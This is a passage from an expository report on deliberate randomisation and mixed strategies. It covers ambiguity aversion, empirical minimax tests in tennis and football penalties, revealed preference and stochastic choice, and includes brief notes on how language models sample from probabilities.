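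The benefit of randomising is sometimes small. Icard also describes a motorist who will meet 35 stop signs at empty intersections. Each sign has a 10 per cent chance of a police officer, who will fine him 20 if he skips it. Stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K because the wear on the car builds up. Stopping at every sign costs 28.1. The best plan is to skip any three signs, at an expected cost of 27.1, but the motorist has to remember how many he has skipped. With no memory, he can skip each sign with a probability of 10 per cent, at an expected cost of 27.4.

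Not all of Icard's examples work this way. A restaurant owner wants to estimate how many different people visited in a year without keeping a list. One method is to pick a function at random at the start that assigns each customer a number between 0 and 1. The owner remembers only the smallest number so far, and at the end divides 1 by it. No fixed method with so little memory gives a reasonable estimate for every possible series of visits. But the only random draw comes at the start, so the method is a mixture of fixed ones. If the owner had a probability for each series of visits, some fixed function would do at least as well on average. The advantage of randomising here is a guarantee against the worst case, as it was for Yudkowsky's program.

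### Hedging when the probabilities are unknown

Some people have a good memory but no probabilities to work with. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described deliberate, orderly choices that do not fit any set of probabilities. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, used a version with two urns. One contains 49 white balls and 51 red. The other contains 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. The subject bets on white, green or yellow, and wins if a ball drawn from the relevant urn has that colour.

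Many people bet on white, even though no probability for green makes white the best choice, because if green has less than a 50 per cent chance, yellow has more. These people are *ambiguity averse*, meaning they prefer known odds to unknown ones.

Howard Raiffa responded in 1961 that such a person should toss a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. Whatever colour the ball is, this bet has a 50 per cent chance of winning, compared with 49 per cent for a bet on white.

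A cautious bettor might think that anywhere from 40 to 60 of the balls could be green, and judge each bet by its worst case. Green and yellow are then worth 40 per cent each, white 49 per cent, and tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow 50 per cent. The mixture is worth more than either colour alone, so this way of valuing bets is not convex. This bettor does not meet the premise of having a single probability for each colour. Someone who did would find green or yellow alone at least as good as the coin.

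There are objections to Raiffa's advice. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, points out that the bettor can evaluate the coin in two ways. For each colour of ball, the coin gives a known 50 per cent chance of winning, but for each result of the toss, the bettor has a bet on the unknown urn, with a 40 per cent chance of winning in the worst case. Saito thinks both views are legitimate, and represents a person's attitude by the weight they give to the first. With these numbers, tossing the coin is better than betting on white only if that weight is above 90 per cent.

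Keeping to the result is also difficult. If the coin selects green, the cautious bettor then prefers white, and could keep tossing without ever accepting a result. Raiffa's hedge therefore requires commitment, as the leader's mixture did in an earlier section, even though no opponent is watching. Kuzmics proved in 2017 that people who can randomise and stick to the result never have reason to make a choice that only ambiguity aversion could explain.

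Kuzmics and colleagues tested how people respond to these arguments. In one condition they offered the coin as a fourth bet. A third party would toss it after the balls had been drawn, and the subject could not undo the toss. Some subjects also watched two short videos, one explaining Raiffa's reasoning and the other describing the unknown odds after each result of the toss. Each subject made a single choice.

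| | Chose white, no videos | Chose white, both videos |
|---|---|---|
| Coin not offered as a bet | 45% | 58% |
| Coin offered as a bet | 37% | 23% |

Each cell had only 54 to 60 people, so the fall from 37 to 23 per cent could be chance. The gap between 58 and 23 per cent is much clearer, though the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. It suggests that many people accept the hedge when someone else will carry it out, but do not trust an imaginary coin of their own.

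### Varied behaviour with no opponent

An observer who sees someone vary their choices when there is no opponent should first ask whether varying them makes the expected result worse. If the options are equally good, it doesn't, and the observer can infer very little from it about the person's aims or ability. The card guesser who says red 30 per cent of the time is right 12 percentage points less often than one who always says blue. None of the cases above justifies this, because the proportions are known and always saying blue requires almost no memory.

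Other variation in choices only appears to leave people worse off. A diner who tries a new dish each week may be following a fixed plan to learn which is best, so visits that look the same to an observer are different situations for the diner. Varied answers can also be a hedge. Experimenters often ask several questions and pay for one drawn at random. A subject who bets on green in one question and on yellow in another then has much the same protection as Raiffa's coin would give. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) tested whether people take advantage of this, and its results suggest that about half of ambiguity-averse subjects treated the whole experiment as a single problem.

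Limited memory is the easiest of these explanations to test, because an experimenter can change how much there is to remember. Armando Machado did this with pigeons in 1993, in experiments that Icard describes. The birds pecked a left or a right key, and were more likely to get food the more evenly they produced all possible sequences of a given length. For sequences of length one, the best fixed pattern is to alternate, and the pigeons learned it. For length two it is left, left, right, right, which they learned with a little more difficulty. For length three the shortest perfect pattern has eight pecks: three left, one right, one left, three right. No pigeon learned it. Almost all of them came to peck in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tosses, which balances the sequences fairly well in the long run. The pigeons may have lacked the memory to carry out the longer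 pattern, but it is also harder to discover, as Icard acknowledges, so they may never have found it.

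## Telling deliberate mixing from noise in observed play

A professional tennis player usually serves as far to one side of the service box as seems prudent, and the receiver has to guess which side. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, treat each point as a separate, small zero-sum game. The table shows the server's chance of winning the point in an example they invented to resemble real matches.

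| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Server aims left | 58% | 79% |
| Server aims right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium the receiver leans left two thirds of the time, and the server aims left 8 times in 15. The server then wins 65 per cent of points whether aiming left or right.

### Two marks of equilibrium play

In a real match, nobody knows the four numbers in the table, and an observer cannot see which way the receiver decided to lean. The observer sees only where each serve went and who won the point, but that is enough to check two predictions.

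The first is equal success. All the actions in an equilibrium mixture have the same expected payoff, so a server should win equally often when serving to the left and to the right. If a server wins 70 per cent of points on the left and 60 per cent on the right, and the gap is too large to be luck, at least one player is making a mistake.

The server's win rates on the left and right depend on how often the receiver leans each way, so equal rates are evidence about the receiver's mixing, not the server's. In the example, if the receiver leaned each way half the time, the server would win 68.5 per cent of points on the left and 61 per cent on the right. If the receiver leans left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65 per cent on each side, even when serving left nine times in ten. To check the server's proportions, an observer would need the receiver's success rate for each way of leaning,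 which tennis records do not contain.

The second prediction is serial independence, which means that the direction of one serve should not depend on earlier serves. Walker and Wooders had shown earlier that equilibrium play in a tennis match requires each player to treat every point as if it were the only one, regardless of the score or previous points.

Each check can miss what the other finds. If the mismatcher switches sides 60 per cent of the time and the matcher expects a switch every time, the mismatcher wins 40 per cent of the rounds played with heads and 40 per cent of those played with tails. The success rates are equal, so only the second check would reveal the habit that the matcher is exploiting.

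A player who passes both tests may not have chosen to randomise, since the clumsy mismatcher whose coin lands at random would also pass. But equilibrium odds are seldom as simple as 50:50, and noise would match uneven odds only by coincidence. Players who match uneven odds, or whose behaviour changes with the opponent, therefore provide better evidence of deliberate mixing.

### How the tests work and what they miss

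When Pete Sampras served to Andre Agassi from the right-hand side of the court in the 1995 US Open final, he won 20 of 33 points (61 per cent) with serves to the left and 22 of 26 (85 per cent) with serves to the right. At his overall rate of 71 per cent, he would have won about 23.5 points on the left and 18.5 on the right. Pearson's chi-square, a standard test, measures how far the actual counts are from these expected counts. If his true chances of winning were the same in both directions, a gap this large would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

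Researchers usually reject a hypothesis when a result as extreme as the one observed would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the hypothesis were true. Even if everybody plays perfectly, researchers will reject it for about one player in 20, so when they test many players, they need to check whether they get more rejections than that.

To test for serial independence, researchers count *runs*, which are unbroken strings of the same action. The sequence left, left, right, left has three. If a player makes a choices of one kind and b of the other in random order, the expected number of runs is 1 + 2ab/(a + b). In one match, Stefan Edberg served 47 times to the left and 22 times to the right from one side of the court. He produced 40 runs, when a random order would average 31, so he was switching too often. In another match, Pat Cash served 37 times in each direction and switched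 too rarely, producing 28 runs when the average would be 38.

Both tests are weak in small samples. With about 75 serves, typical of one player serving from one side in a long match, a test would detect a receiver who leans each way equally often only about one time in ten. Walker and Wooders combined 40 such sets of serves and calculated that their joint test would detect the mistake 58 per cent of the time if every receiver leaned each way equally often, and 98 per cent of the time if every receiver leaned left only 40 per cent of the time.

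Very large samples can cause the opposite problem. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) simulated 7,000 records of 30 serves each, with every receiver mixing perfectly. One of the tests from the earlier tennis study rejected equilibrium every time, because it relies on an approximation whose small errors add up over thousands of short records.

### A card game in the laboratory

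O'Neill (1987), in *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, designed a game that was easy to understand and whose solution did not depend on how much the players valued money. Each player has an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both show a card at the same time. The first player wins if both show jokers, or if they show different cards and neither is a joker. Otherwise the second player wins.

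If the second player shows the joker with probability j and splits the rest evenly among the number cards, the first player wins with probability j by showing a joker and 2(1 − j)/3 by showing a number card. These probabilities are equal at j = 0.4. The same calculation for the other side gives 0.4, so both players should show the joker 40 per cent of the time and each number card 20 per cent of the time.

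Fifty people played in 25 fixed pairs for 105 rounds, and the winner of each round received five cents. On average, the first players showed the joker 36 per cent of the time and the second players 43 per cent. O'Neill reported that the average frequencies and the proportion of wins almost exactly matched the theory, although individuals differed from one another more than it predicts.

The individual figures, which Walker and Wooders later published, fit the theory much less well. One person showed the joker in 16 per cent of rounds and another in 72 per cent. A player drawing at random with the right odds would fall outside the range of about 30 to 50 per cent only one time in 20. The 72 per cent player's opponent won 83 per cent of rounds when showing a joker and 21 per cent when showing anything else, yet showed the joker only a third of the time and won 42 per cent of rounds overall.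 Always showing the joker would have won 72 per cent, at least until the other player noticed.

In *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalysed O'Neill's data and found less support for the theory than he had. There was strong evidence that choices depended on earlier choices, and several players responded to their opponents' past moves. Responding to past moves makes sense only if a player thinks the opponent is predictable, so Brown and Rosenthal concluded that the players did not believe they were facing equilibrium play. The players also did not get closer to equilibrium with practice.

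Walker and Wooders ran both their tests on the same data. Ten of the 50 players failed the test of equal success, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Fifteen failed the test of serial independence, 13 of them because they switched too often. A group can evidently come close to the equilibrium frequencies even when many of its members are easy to exploit.

### Tennis

The subjects in these experiments had little time to learn and little to gain, so Walker and Wooders studied professional tennis players, who had years of practice at their game. They used ten matches between top men from 1974 to 1997, most of them finals of major tournaments. They divided each match into four records, according to which player was serving and from which side of the court. The 40 records contain 3,026 first serves, excluding the few that went down the middle.

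The servers won 64 per cent of points on the left and 65 per cent on the right. Equal success failed in only one of the 40 records, Sampras's against Agassi, fewer than the two failures expected by chance. A joint test of all 40 was also consistent with the theory. Serial independence failed in five records, three of them because of too much switching, and the joint test clearly rejected it. Psychologists have long found that people who try to produce random sequences switch too often, and even the best tennis players seem to do the same.

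The sample is small, as the power calculations showed, and it may also be biased. Walker and Wooders chose long matches to get more data, but the economist Colin Camerer pointed out that a match may be long precisely because both players are mixing well.

Gauriot and colleagues removed both problems by using every match that the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system recorded between March 2005 and March 2009. After they discarded games with recording errors, they had 465,262 serves from more than 3,000 matches. The results for first serves were:

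| | First serves | Points won, serve to left | Points won, serve to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, from right side of court | 118,843 | 65.02% | 64.71% |
| Men, from left side of court | 107,455 | 63.94% | 63.78% |
| Women, from right side of court | 57,978 | 57.93% | 56.64% |
| Women, from left side of court | 52,908 | 56.55% | 55.97% |

These totals combine many different pairs of players, so Gauriot and colleagues tested each record separately and then examined the results together. They designed a test that remains valid in large samples. It includes a random draw because win counts are whole numbers and an exact 5 per cent cut-off usually falls between two of them. The draw can change the result, so they ran the test 10,000 times on the same data.

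For men's first serves, only one run in 10,000 rejected equal success. This is impressive because a simulation of similar size suggests that the test would usually detect receivers who leaned left 65 per cent of the time instead of two thirds. For women's first serves, 45 per cent of the runs rejected equal success, so the evidence is borderline. When Gauriot and colleagues split the women by ranking, they found that the departure from equilibrium came from the lower-ranked receivers. Against the higher-ranked half, servers did equally well on both sides.

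Both men and women switched sides too often. The estimates imply that a man who serves to each side equally often overall will follow a serve to the right with another to the right 42 per cent of the time, and a woman 34 per cent. A receiver who noticed this could win more points. In the example at the start of this section, a server who chose sides by tossing a fair coin would win 64 per cent of points against a receiver who knew it. With the women's average tendency to switch, the server would win about 61 per cent, and with the men's about 63 per cent.

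Higher-ranked men showed this tendency less. The best men were the least predictable, which is hard to reconcile with the variation being mere error, since the best players should then be the most regular. Women showed no such relationship between ranking and switching. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men are under more pressure to mix well because their serves are faster. A man who returns serve in an exploitable way may never reach the tournaments in the sample, while a woman can more easily make up for it later in the point.

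### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football is closer to the textbook game than a tennis serve is, because it usually ends as soon as both players have acted. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, too fast for a goalkeeper to wait and see where it is going.

Most players take few penalties and seldom face the same goalkeeper twice, which makes deliberate mixing hard to tell from noise. In 2002, Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose therefore looked for predictions that still hold when different players are pooled. According to Gauriot and colleagues, the three collected all 459 penalties taken in the top French and Italian leagues over three years. The data matched several of these predictions, including that kickers should choose the centre of the goal more often than goalkeepers do. The evidence that each kicker scores equally often with each choice was weaker. Only 27 kickers in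 the subsample had taken at least five kicks, and at the looser 10 per cent level the test rejected equal success for five of them, compared with the 2.7 expected by chance.

Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, gathered 1,417 penalties from 1995 to 2000, mostly from Spain, Italy and England. He sorted the kicks by the kicker's *natural side*, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right, and counted the few kicks to the centre as natural. The scoring rates were:

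| | Goalkeeper goes to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper goes to kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to weaker side | 58.30% | 94.97% |
| Kick to natural side | 92.91% | 69.92% |

The method used in the courier game also gives the equilibrium here. If the goalkeeper goes to the weaker side with probability g, the kicker's two options are equally good when 58.30g + 94.97(1 − g) = 92.91g + 69.92(1 − g), which gives g = 0.42. The kicker's odds are those that make the goalkeeper's two options equally good.

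| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper goes to weaker side | 41.99% | 42.31% |
| Kicker aims at weaker side | 38.54% | 39.98% |

The match is remarkably close, and the uneven odds make it informative. If kickers had chosen sides by tossing a coin, goalkeepers would have kept the ball out about 24 per cent of the time by going to the weaker side and 18 per cent by going to the natural side. The 20 goalkeepers who had faced at least 30 penalties succeeded 19 and 21 per cent of the time, respectively. Because penalty records show what both players did, Palacios-Huerta could test both players' choices, which the tennis researchers could not.

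He also tested those goalkeepers and 22 kickers individually. Three of the 42 players failed the test of equal success and two failed the test of serial independence. Chance alone would produce about two failures on each test. As a group, the footballers were the first players in a natural setting to pass both. But a kicker with 40 penalties fails the equal-success test only if his scoring rates on the two sides differ by at least about 25 percentage points. One kicker scored with all 16 kicks to his weaker side and 18 of 24 to his natural side, which was just enough to fail. The joint tests are stronger. If every opponent had chosen sides equally often, these tests would have detected it 70 per cent of the time from the kickers' results and 92 per cent of the time from the goalkeepers'.

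Footballers' penalty choices may be independent of their past choices partly because penalties are infrequent. Most players are involved in no more than 15 to 20 a season, so weeks may pass between them, whereas a tennis player serves again within a minute. Palacios-Huerta replied that professionals keep written records of their opponents, and that he also found no pattern in penalty shootouts, where the kicks follow one another quickly.

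Gauriot and colleagues object that his tests treat all of a player's opponents as the same, which can make perfect play look wrong. Suppose a kicker scores 90 per cent of the time on either side against one goalkeeper and 70 per cent on either side against another. In equilibrium, he kicks left 70 per cent of the time against the first and 30 per cent against the second. If he faces both equally often, his combined success rate will be 84 per cent on the left and 76 per cent on the right, although he and both goalkeepers are playing perfectly.

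In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) avoided the problem by having junior footballers take repeated penalties against the same opponents. The results were broadly consistent with equilibrium. An earlier version of the study, *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, confirmed that pooling data from different opponents leads researchers to reject the theory when it is true.

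It is less clear whether footballers' ability to randomise extends beyond penalty kicks. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional players also followed the equilibrium in abstract laboratory games. Levitt, List and Reiley could not replicate this in 2010, and in the same year Wooders argued that the original data did not fit the equilibrium.

### Baseball and American football

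Even experts playing for high stakes do not always mix their choices as minimax theory predicts. Kovash and Levitt's *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (2009) examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 American football plays. It argued that earlier studies of professionals had often supported the theory because their samples were too small to contradict it.

Pitchers appeared to throw too many fastballs, and football teams passed too rarely. Both also alternated their choices too much. By a rough calculation, correcting these mistakes could give a baseball team up to two more wins a year and a football team more than half a win a season.

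Small samples cannot fully explain the earlier results, because the men in the later tennis study passed the test of equal success with more than 200,000 first serves. Differences between the sports may matter more. A tennis serve leads to a point that one side wins, whereas most pitches only change the count of balls and strikes, and most football plays only move the ball up or down the field. To compare two kinds of pitch, a researcher must value each of these intermediate results, and an error in those values could look like an error by the pitcher. Players and coaches may have the same difficulty, because they can see whether a pass succeeded but cannot easily see how it changed the team's chances of winning.

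The alternation is harder to explain away, because an opponent can exploit a pattern in the order of choices regardless of the exact value of each choice.

### When the payoffs or the opponent change

A different kind of experiment changes the game and watches which players respond. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had people play matching pennies once for money, with payoffs in cents as follows (the row player's first):

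| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | X, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

They set X to 80, 320 or 44, which changes only the row player's payoff. As in the concert game, the row player's equilibrium odds should stay the same, at half the time on Top in all three games, while the column player's should change a great deal.

| X | Row chooses Top: predicted | Row chooses Top: observed | Column chooses Left: predicted | Column chooses Left: observed |
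|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The prediction was almost exactly right in the symmetric game. But when X was 320, nearly every row player chose Top, the row with the big prize, and when X was 44, nearly everyone avoided it. The success in the symmetric game may therefore be a coincidence, since people who see no difference between two options will split about evenly whether or not they are thinking strategically.

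Most row players still chose the better reply to what the column players did. When X was 320, enough column players chose Left to make Top worth 85 cents on average and Bottom 74. When X was 44, Top was worth 43 cents and Bottom 48. Most column players also chose the better reply to what the row players did. People on both sides seem to have responded sensibly but imperfectly, and the minority who chose the worse option changed the best reply for everybody else. Large private differences in taste, of the kind that Harsanyi's purification theorem shrinks to zero, could have a similar effect. Each person played only once, so these results can't show whether any individual randomised.

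Changing the opponent can also help show whether mixing is deliberate. Tervo and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had rats compete against computer programs that tried to predict their choices. The rats used past choices and rewards to outguess weaker programs, but when a program was too strong to beat this way, they switched to nearly random choices and ignored which actions had recently been rewarded.

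The researchers could shift rats between these two modes by altering signals from the locus coeruleus, a small region deep in the brain, to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps animals act on experience. A constant amount of noise in the rats' decisions would not explain this, because the same rats played in an orderly way when doing so was rewarded. They may have stopped relying on a model of the opponent that kept failing, rather than chosen to randomise. Either way, how much their choices varied depended on whether they could predict the opponent.

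### Knowing the odds and producing them

To play a mixed equilibrium, a player has to find the right probabilities and then follow them without falling into a pattern. Many of O'Neill's subjects failed at both. The tennis servers who switched too often fell into a pattern, but nobody can tell from the records whether their overall proportions were right.

An experimenter can separate choosing the odds from producing a random sequence by doing the randomising for the players. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, used O'Neill's card game and elicited the mixtures that people intended to play. If players had only had trouble producing random sequences, their intended mixtures should have been close to 40 per cent jokers. They were not, so at least part of the failure comes from choosing the wrong odds.

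The second task is also difficult by itself. When researchers ask for a random sequence, with no opponent and no odds to work out, most people avoid repeating themselves. Palacios-Huerta cites a 1986 experiment by Allen Neuringer in which some people learned to choose randomly after several hours of training. Someone who knows the odds can instead use a coin, a die or the second hand of a watch.

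The same distinction applies to language models. A model generates text by giving each possible next word a probability and drawing at random according to these probabilities, but they may differ from the odds it would state. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Xiao and colleagues asked models to simulate tosses of a coin with a given bias. The models could often describe the distribution correctly but still failed to draw from it faithfully. Having the model repeatedly accept or reject proposed tosses reduced the error.

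Models can also have trouble finding the odds. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024), Alonso Silva found that models did well on famous games but worse when the rules changed slightly, and that they improved considerably when they could write and run code. Newer models may do better. A program can calculate the equilibrium and then call a random number generator. A player who uses such a program may still get the odds wrong, but will not switch sides too often.

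## Coherence as consistent preference

To test for deliberate mixing, researchers compare a player's choices with the odds recommended in game theory. In an older test of coherence, economists check whether a person could have made all of their choices by following a single ranking of the options. This test compares the choices with each other, so it doesn't require any recommended odds.

### Transitivity and revealed preference

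A person's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if preferring A to B and B to C means also preferring A to C, and the same holds for indifference. When preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, an observer can give each option a number, called its *utility*, so that the person always prefers the option with the higher number.

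Economists cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from choices. Under the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, someone who chooses A when B is available must never choose B when A is available. For a shopper, "available" means affordable.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought for $10 | Cost of the other day's basket |
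|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $8 |

On both Monday and Tuesday, the shopper turned down the other day's basket, although buying it would have left $2 to spend on more fruit. No ranking in which more fruit is better is consistent with both choices.

The *generalised axiom* covers longer chains of choices. Suppose the shopper chose A when B was affordable, B when C was affordable, and so on down to Z. The shopper must never choose Z on a day when A costs strictly less than Z. Sydney Afriat showed in the 1960s, in slightly different terms, that a finite set of purchases passes this test exactly when some utility function that rises with the quantity of goods explains all the purchases.

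*Afriat's efficiency index* measures how serious the contradictions are. Economists calculate it by shrinking every budget by the same fraction until the contradictions disappear. With budgets of $9 instead of $10, the shopper could still have afforded the rejected baskets with money to spare. With $8, the shopper could only just have afforded them and could have been indifferent between the two baskets, so the index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1. An index of 0.8 means that the shopper behaves like somebody who wastes up to a fifth of the money.

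### The money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is that a person who violates it can lose money without getting anything in return. Imagine a collector who prefers vase A to vase B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay $1 to trade any vase for one they prefer. The collector starts with A, pays a dealer $1 to swap it for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The collector now has the original vase back but is $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

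This *money pump* works only if the collector keeps the same preferences throughout and accepts each offer without thinking about the next. A collector who foresees the whole series of offers can refuse the first swap. Cyclic preferences therefore expose their owner to a loss but do not guarantee it.

In matching pennies, a player who chooses consistently can lose money to an observant opponent. A mismatcher who shows heads in every round passes all the tests above, since the choices fit a preference for heads over tails, but a matcher who notices the pattern will win a dollar a round. A mismatcher who tosses a fair coin has a 99.8 per cent chance of breaking the weak axiom within ten rounds, yet no opponent can profit from it. The money-pump argument applies to goods whose value to the owner stays the same. The value of showing heads depends on what the opponent does, so a fixed preference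 for one side does not protect a player from exploitation.

### Two answers to the same question

Someone who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday from the same two options violates the weak axiom. The generalised axiom allows this if the two options cost the same, because the person may be indifferent between them.

Indifference can explain varying choices only when the person values the options exactly equally. If 10 cents is added to A, a person who was indifferent between A and B should now choose A every time. If their choices still vary, explaining this by indifference would make their preferences intransitive, because the improved A would be as good as B and B as good as the original A, even though the improved A is better than the original. People often keep varying after small improvements, so economists and psychologists have developed probabilistic versions of the tests.

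In *random-utility models*, the value of an option changes from one occasion to the next, and the person always picks whichever option is worth more at the time. In the psychologist Louis Thurstone's version, each value follows a bell curve around an average. Suppose the values of two options each have a standard deviation of 1. The person chooses the option with the higher average 76 per cent of the time if the averages are one unit apart, and 98 per cent of the time if they are three units apart.

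R. Duncan Luce proposed a simpler rule in which each option has a fixed weight and the person chooses it with a probability proportional to that weight. If A, B and C have weights of 6, 3 and 2, the person chooses A over B 67 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent of the time and A over C 75 per cent of the time.

These figures satisfy both of the main probabilistic versions of transitivity. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that, under the same conditions, they choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of the other two choices. Luce's rule always satisfies both. Thurstone's model satisfies the weak version when the values vary independently, because the person then chooses the option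 with the higher average value more than half the time.

Language models follow Luce's rule trivially, because they draw each word at random according to its probability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), its choices follow exactly the conditional logit, a standard random-utility model that Daniel McFadden introduced in 1972. Any model that answers this way fits the formula for a single question, however senseless its answers are. It has stable preferences only if the weights it gives the options stay the same when the question changes in ways that should not matter. The same paper found that its models failed mainly in this respect.

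### A cycle of optimal choices

In an example invented for this report, two people play rock-paper-scissors, but in each game the rules limit both of them to the same two moves.

| Moves open to both players | Best move | Why it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Rock and paper | Paper | Beats rock, ties with paper |
| Paper and scissors | Scissors | Beats paper, ties with scissors |
| Rock and scissors | Rock | Beats scissors, ties with rock |

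In each game, one move is better whatever the opponent does, so a good player always chooses it and has no need to randomise. But an observer who records only the menus and the choices will see paper chosen over rock, scissors over paper and rock over scissors. These choices form a cycle like the collector's, although each one is optimal.

The cycle appears because the menu changes the opponent's options too. Paper is safe against an opponent who can only play rock or paper, but not against one who might play scissors. In every game, the player prefers a win to a tie and a tie to a loss. A dealer could not use the cycle as a money pump either, because two good players tie in all three games and so neither would pay to move from one game to another.

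If only one player is limited to two moves, the moves that player should favour form a cycle. Suppose the limited player can use only rock or paper. The opponent has no reason to play rock, since paper always does better against these two moves. If the limited player plays rock with probability r, their average payoff is −r against paper and 2r − 1 against scissors. These are equal at r = 1/3, so the best strategy is to play paper two thirds of the time. By the same reasoning, a player limited to scissors and paper should play scissors two thirds of the time, and one limited to rock and scissors should play rock two thirds of the time.

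These odds violate weak stochastic transitivity, so neither Luce's rule nor Thurstone's model with independent values can produce them. A looser random-utility model can produce them if a person's ranking on each occasion is equally likely to be paper–rock–scissors, scissors–paper–rock or rock–scissors–paper. A perfect fit to a random-utility model therefore does not prove that someone's tastes fluctuate, because the player in this example always wants the same thing.

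### People who vary their answers on purpose

Random-utility models imply that people do not intend to vary their choices. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) tested this by asking people the same question several times in a row, after telling them it would be repeated.

Eighty students in Los Angeles chose between paired lotteries with known odds. In one pair, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces of a four-sided die and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 tokens on two faces and 94 on the other two. A token was worth 5 cents. In the first part of the experiment, questions were repeated far apart, and the students did not know about the repetition. In a later part, they answered each question three times in a row.

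| Type of question | Varied their answers when repetitions were far apart | Varied their answers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery is better by any standard | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery is clearly better | 3% | 6% |
| Neither is clearly better | 90% | 70% |

Agranov and Ortoleva found that 61 per cent of the students varied their answers to at least one question of this type both when the repetitions were far apart and when they were close together, while 23 per cent did so only when they were far apart. Changes of mood could explain why people answer differently half an hour apart, but are a less likely explanation for answers given seconds apart. Miscalculation is also less likely to explain these, since a person who has just worked out an answer has no reason to work it out again. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random-utility model could still fit if tastes changed between one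 question and the next.

Other evidence also suggests the students varied their answers deliberately. In one repetition of each question, they could pay a token to have the computer toss a coin between the two lotteries, and 29 per cent did so at least once. Nobody who preferred one lottery at that moment, even temporarily, should pay for this. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row said they had meant to, often to hedge or diversify. When the researchers multiplied the stakes by ten for one of the questions, half of a new group still varied their answers.

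Indifference is not a good explanation either. Some of the questions that produced the most variation offered lotteries more than seven tokens apart in expected value, while students almost never varied their choice on a question where the gap was half a token and one lottery was better by any standard. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the main result and found that neither task difficulty nor mental effort could explain it. Their subjects varied their choices more when the lotteries' most noticeable features favoured different options.

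### When a preference for mixing breaks expected utility

Under expected utility theory, the value of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. By the averaging argument from earlier sections, nobody who follows the theory can strictly prefer a coin toss between two lotteries to both lotteries. A person who is indifferent between the lotteries can toss a coin without violating the theory, but should not pay to do so.

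A bettor who strictly prefers Raiffa's hedge violates the theory, but a leader can strictly prefer committing to a mixed strategy without violating it, because the follower responds to the probabilities.

The students in Los Angeles knew all the odds and faced no opponent, so those who strictly preferred to vary their answers violated expected utility. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors developed a theory of deliberately stochastic choice that could explain this behaviour. As Agranov and Ortoleva describe it, a person has several utility functions in mind and is unsure which to use. For each function, the person finds the certain sum of money that would be as good as the lottery, then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums.

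For example, suppose a person must choose between lottery S, which pays $60 with 90 per cent probability and otherwise nothing, and lottery T, which pays $20 or $100 with equal probability. Suppose also that the person has two ways of valuing money. In the first, a dollar below $20 counts five times as much as a dollar above $20. In the second, a dollar above $60 counts a fifth as much as a dollar below $60.

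| | First view | Second view | Value (the lower one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery S | $46 | $54 | $46 |
| Lottery T | $60 | $44 | $44 |
| A fair coin toss between them | $53 | $49 | $49 |
| S two thirds of the time | $50.67 | $50.67 | $50.67 |

The coin toss is worth more than either lottery because S is weak on the first view and T on the second. The best mixture takes S two thirds of the time. Since the experimenters paid for one decision drawn at random, a student could get almost exactly this mixture by choosing S twice and T once.

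This person has fixed aims and pursues them carefully, yet violates both the weak axiom and expected utility. The theory is still testable because every utility function in it rises with money, so nobody should ever mix in a lottery that is worse under all of them.

### The same people in games and in private choices

People sometimes mix in such lotteries. Rubinstein (2002), in *Irrational diversification in multiple decision problems*, studied tasks like guessing the colours of five spins of a roulette wheel that is 60 per cent red and 40 per cent white, with $1 for each correct guess. The best strategy, as with the deck of cards in an earlier section, is to guess the more common colour every time, but people still varied their guesses.

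Agranov, Healy and Nielsen (2023), in *Stable Randomisation*, investigated whether the people who do this are also the ones who randomise in games. They asked 84 subjects to make each choice 20 times on a single screen, with one of the 20 drawn for payment if that question came up. The experimenters counted a subject as mixing on a question if they picked the same option fewer than 18 times. There were four kinds of choice:

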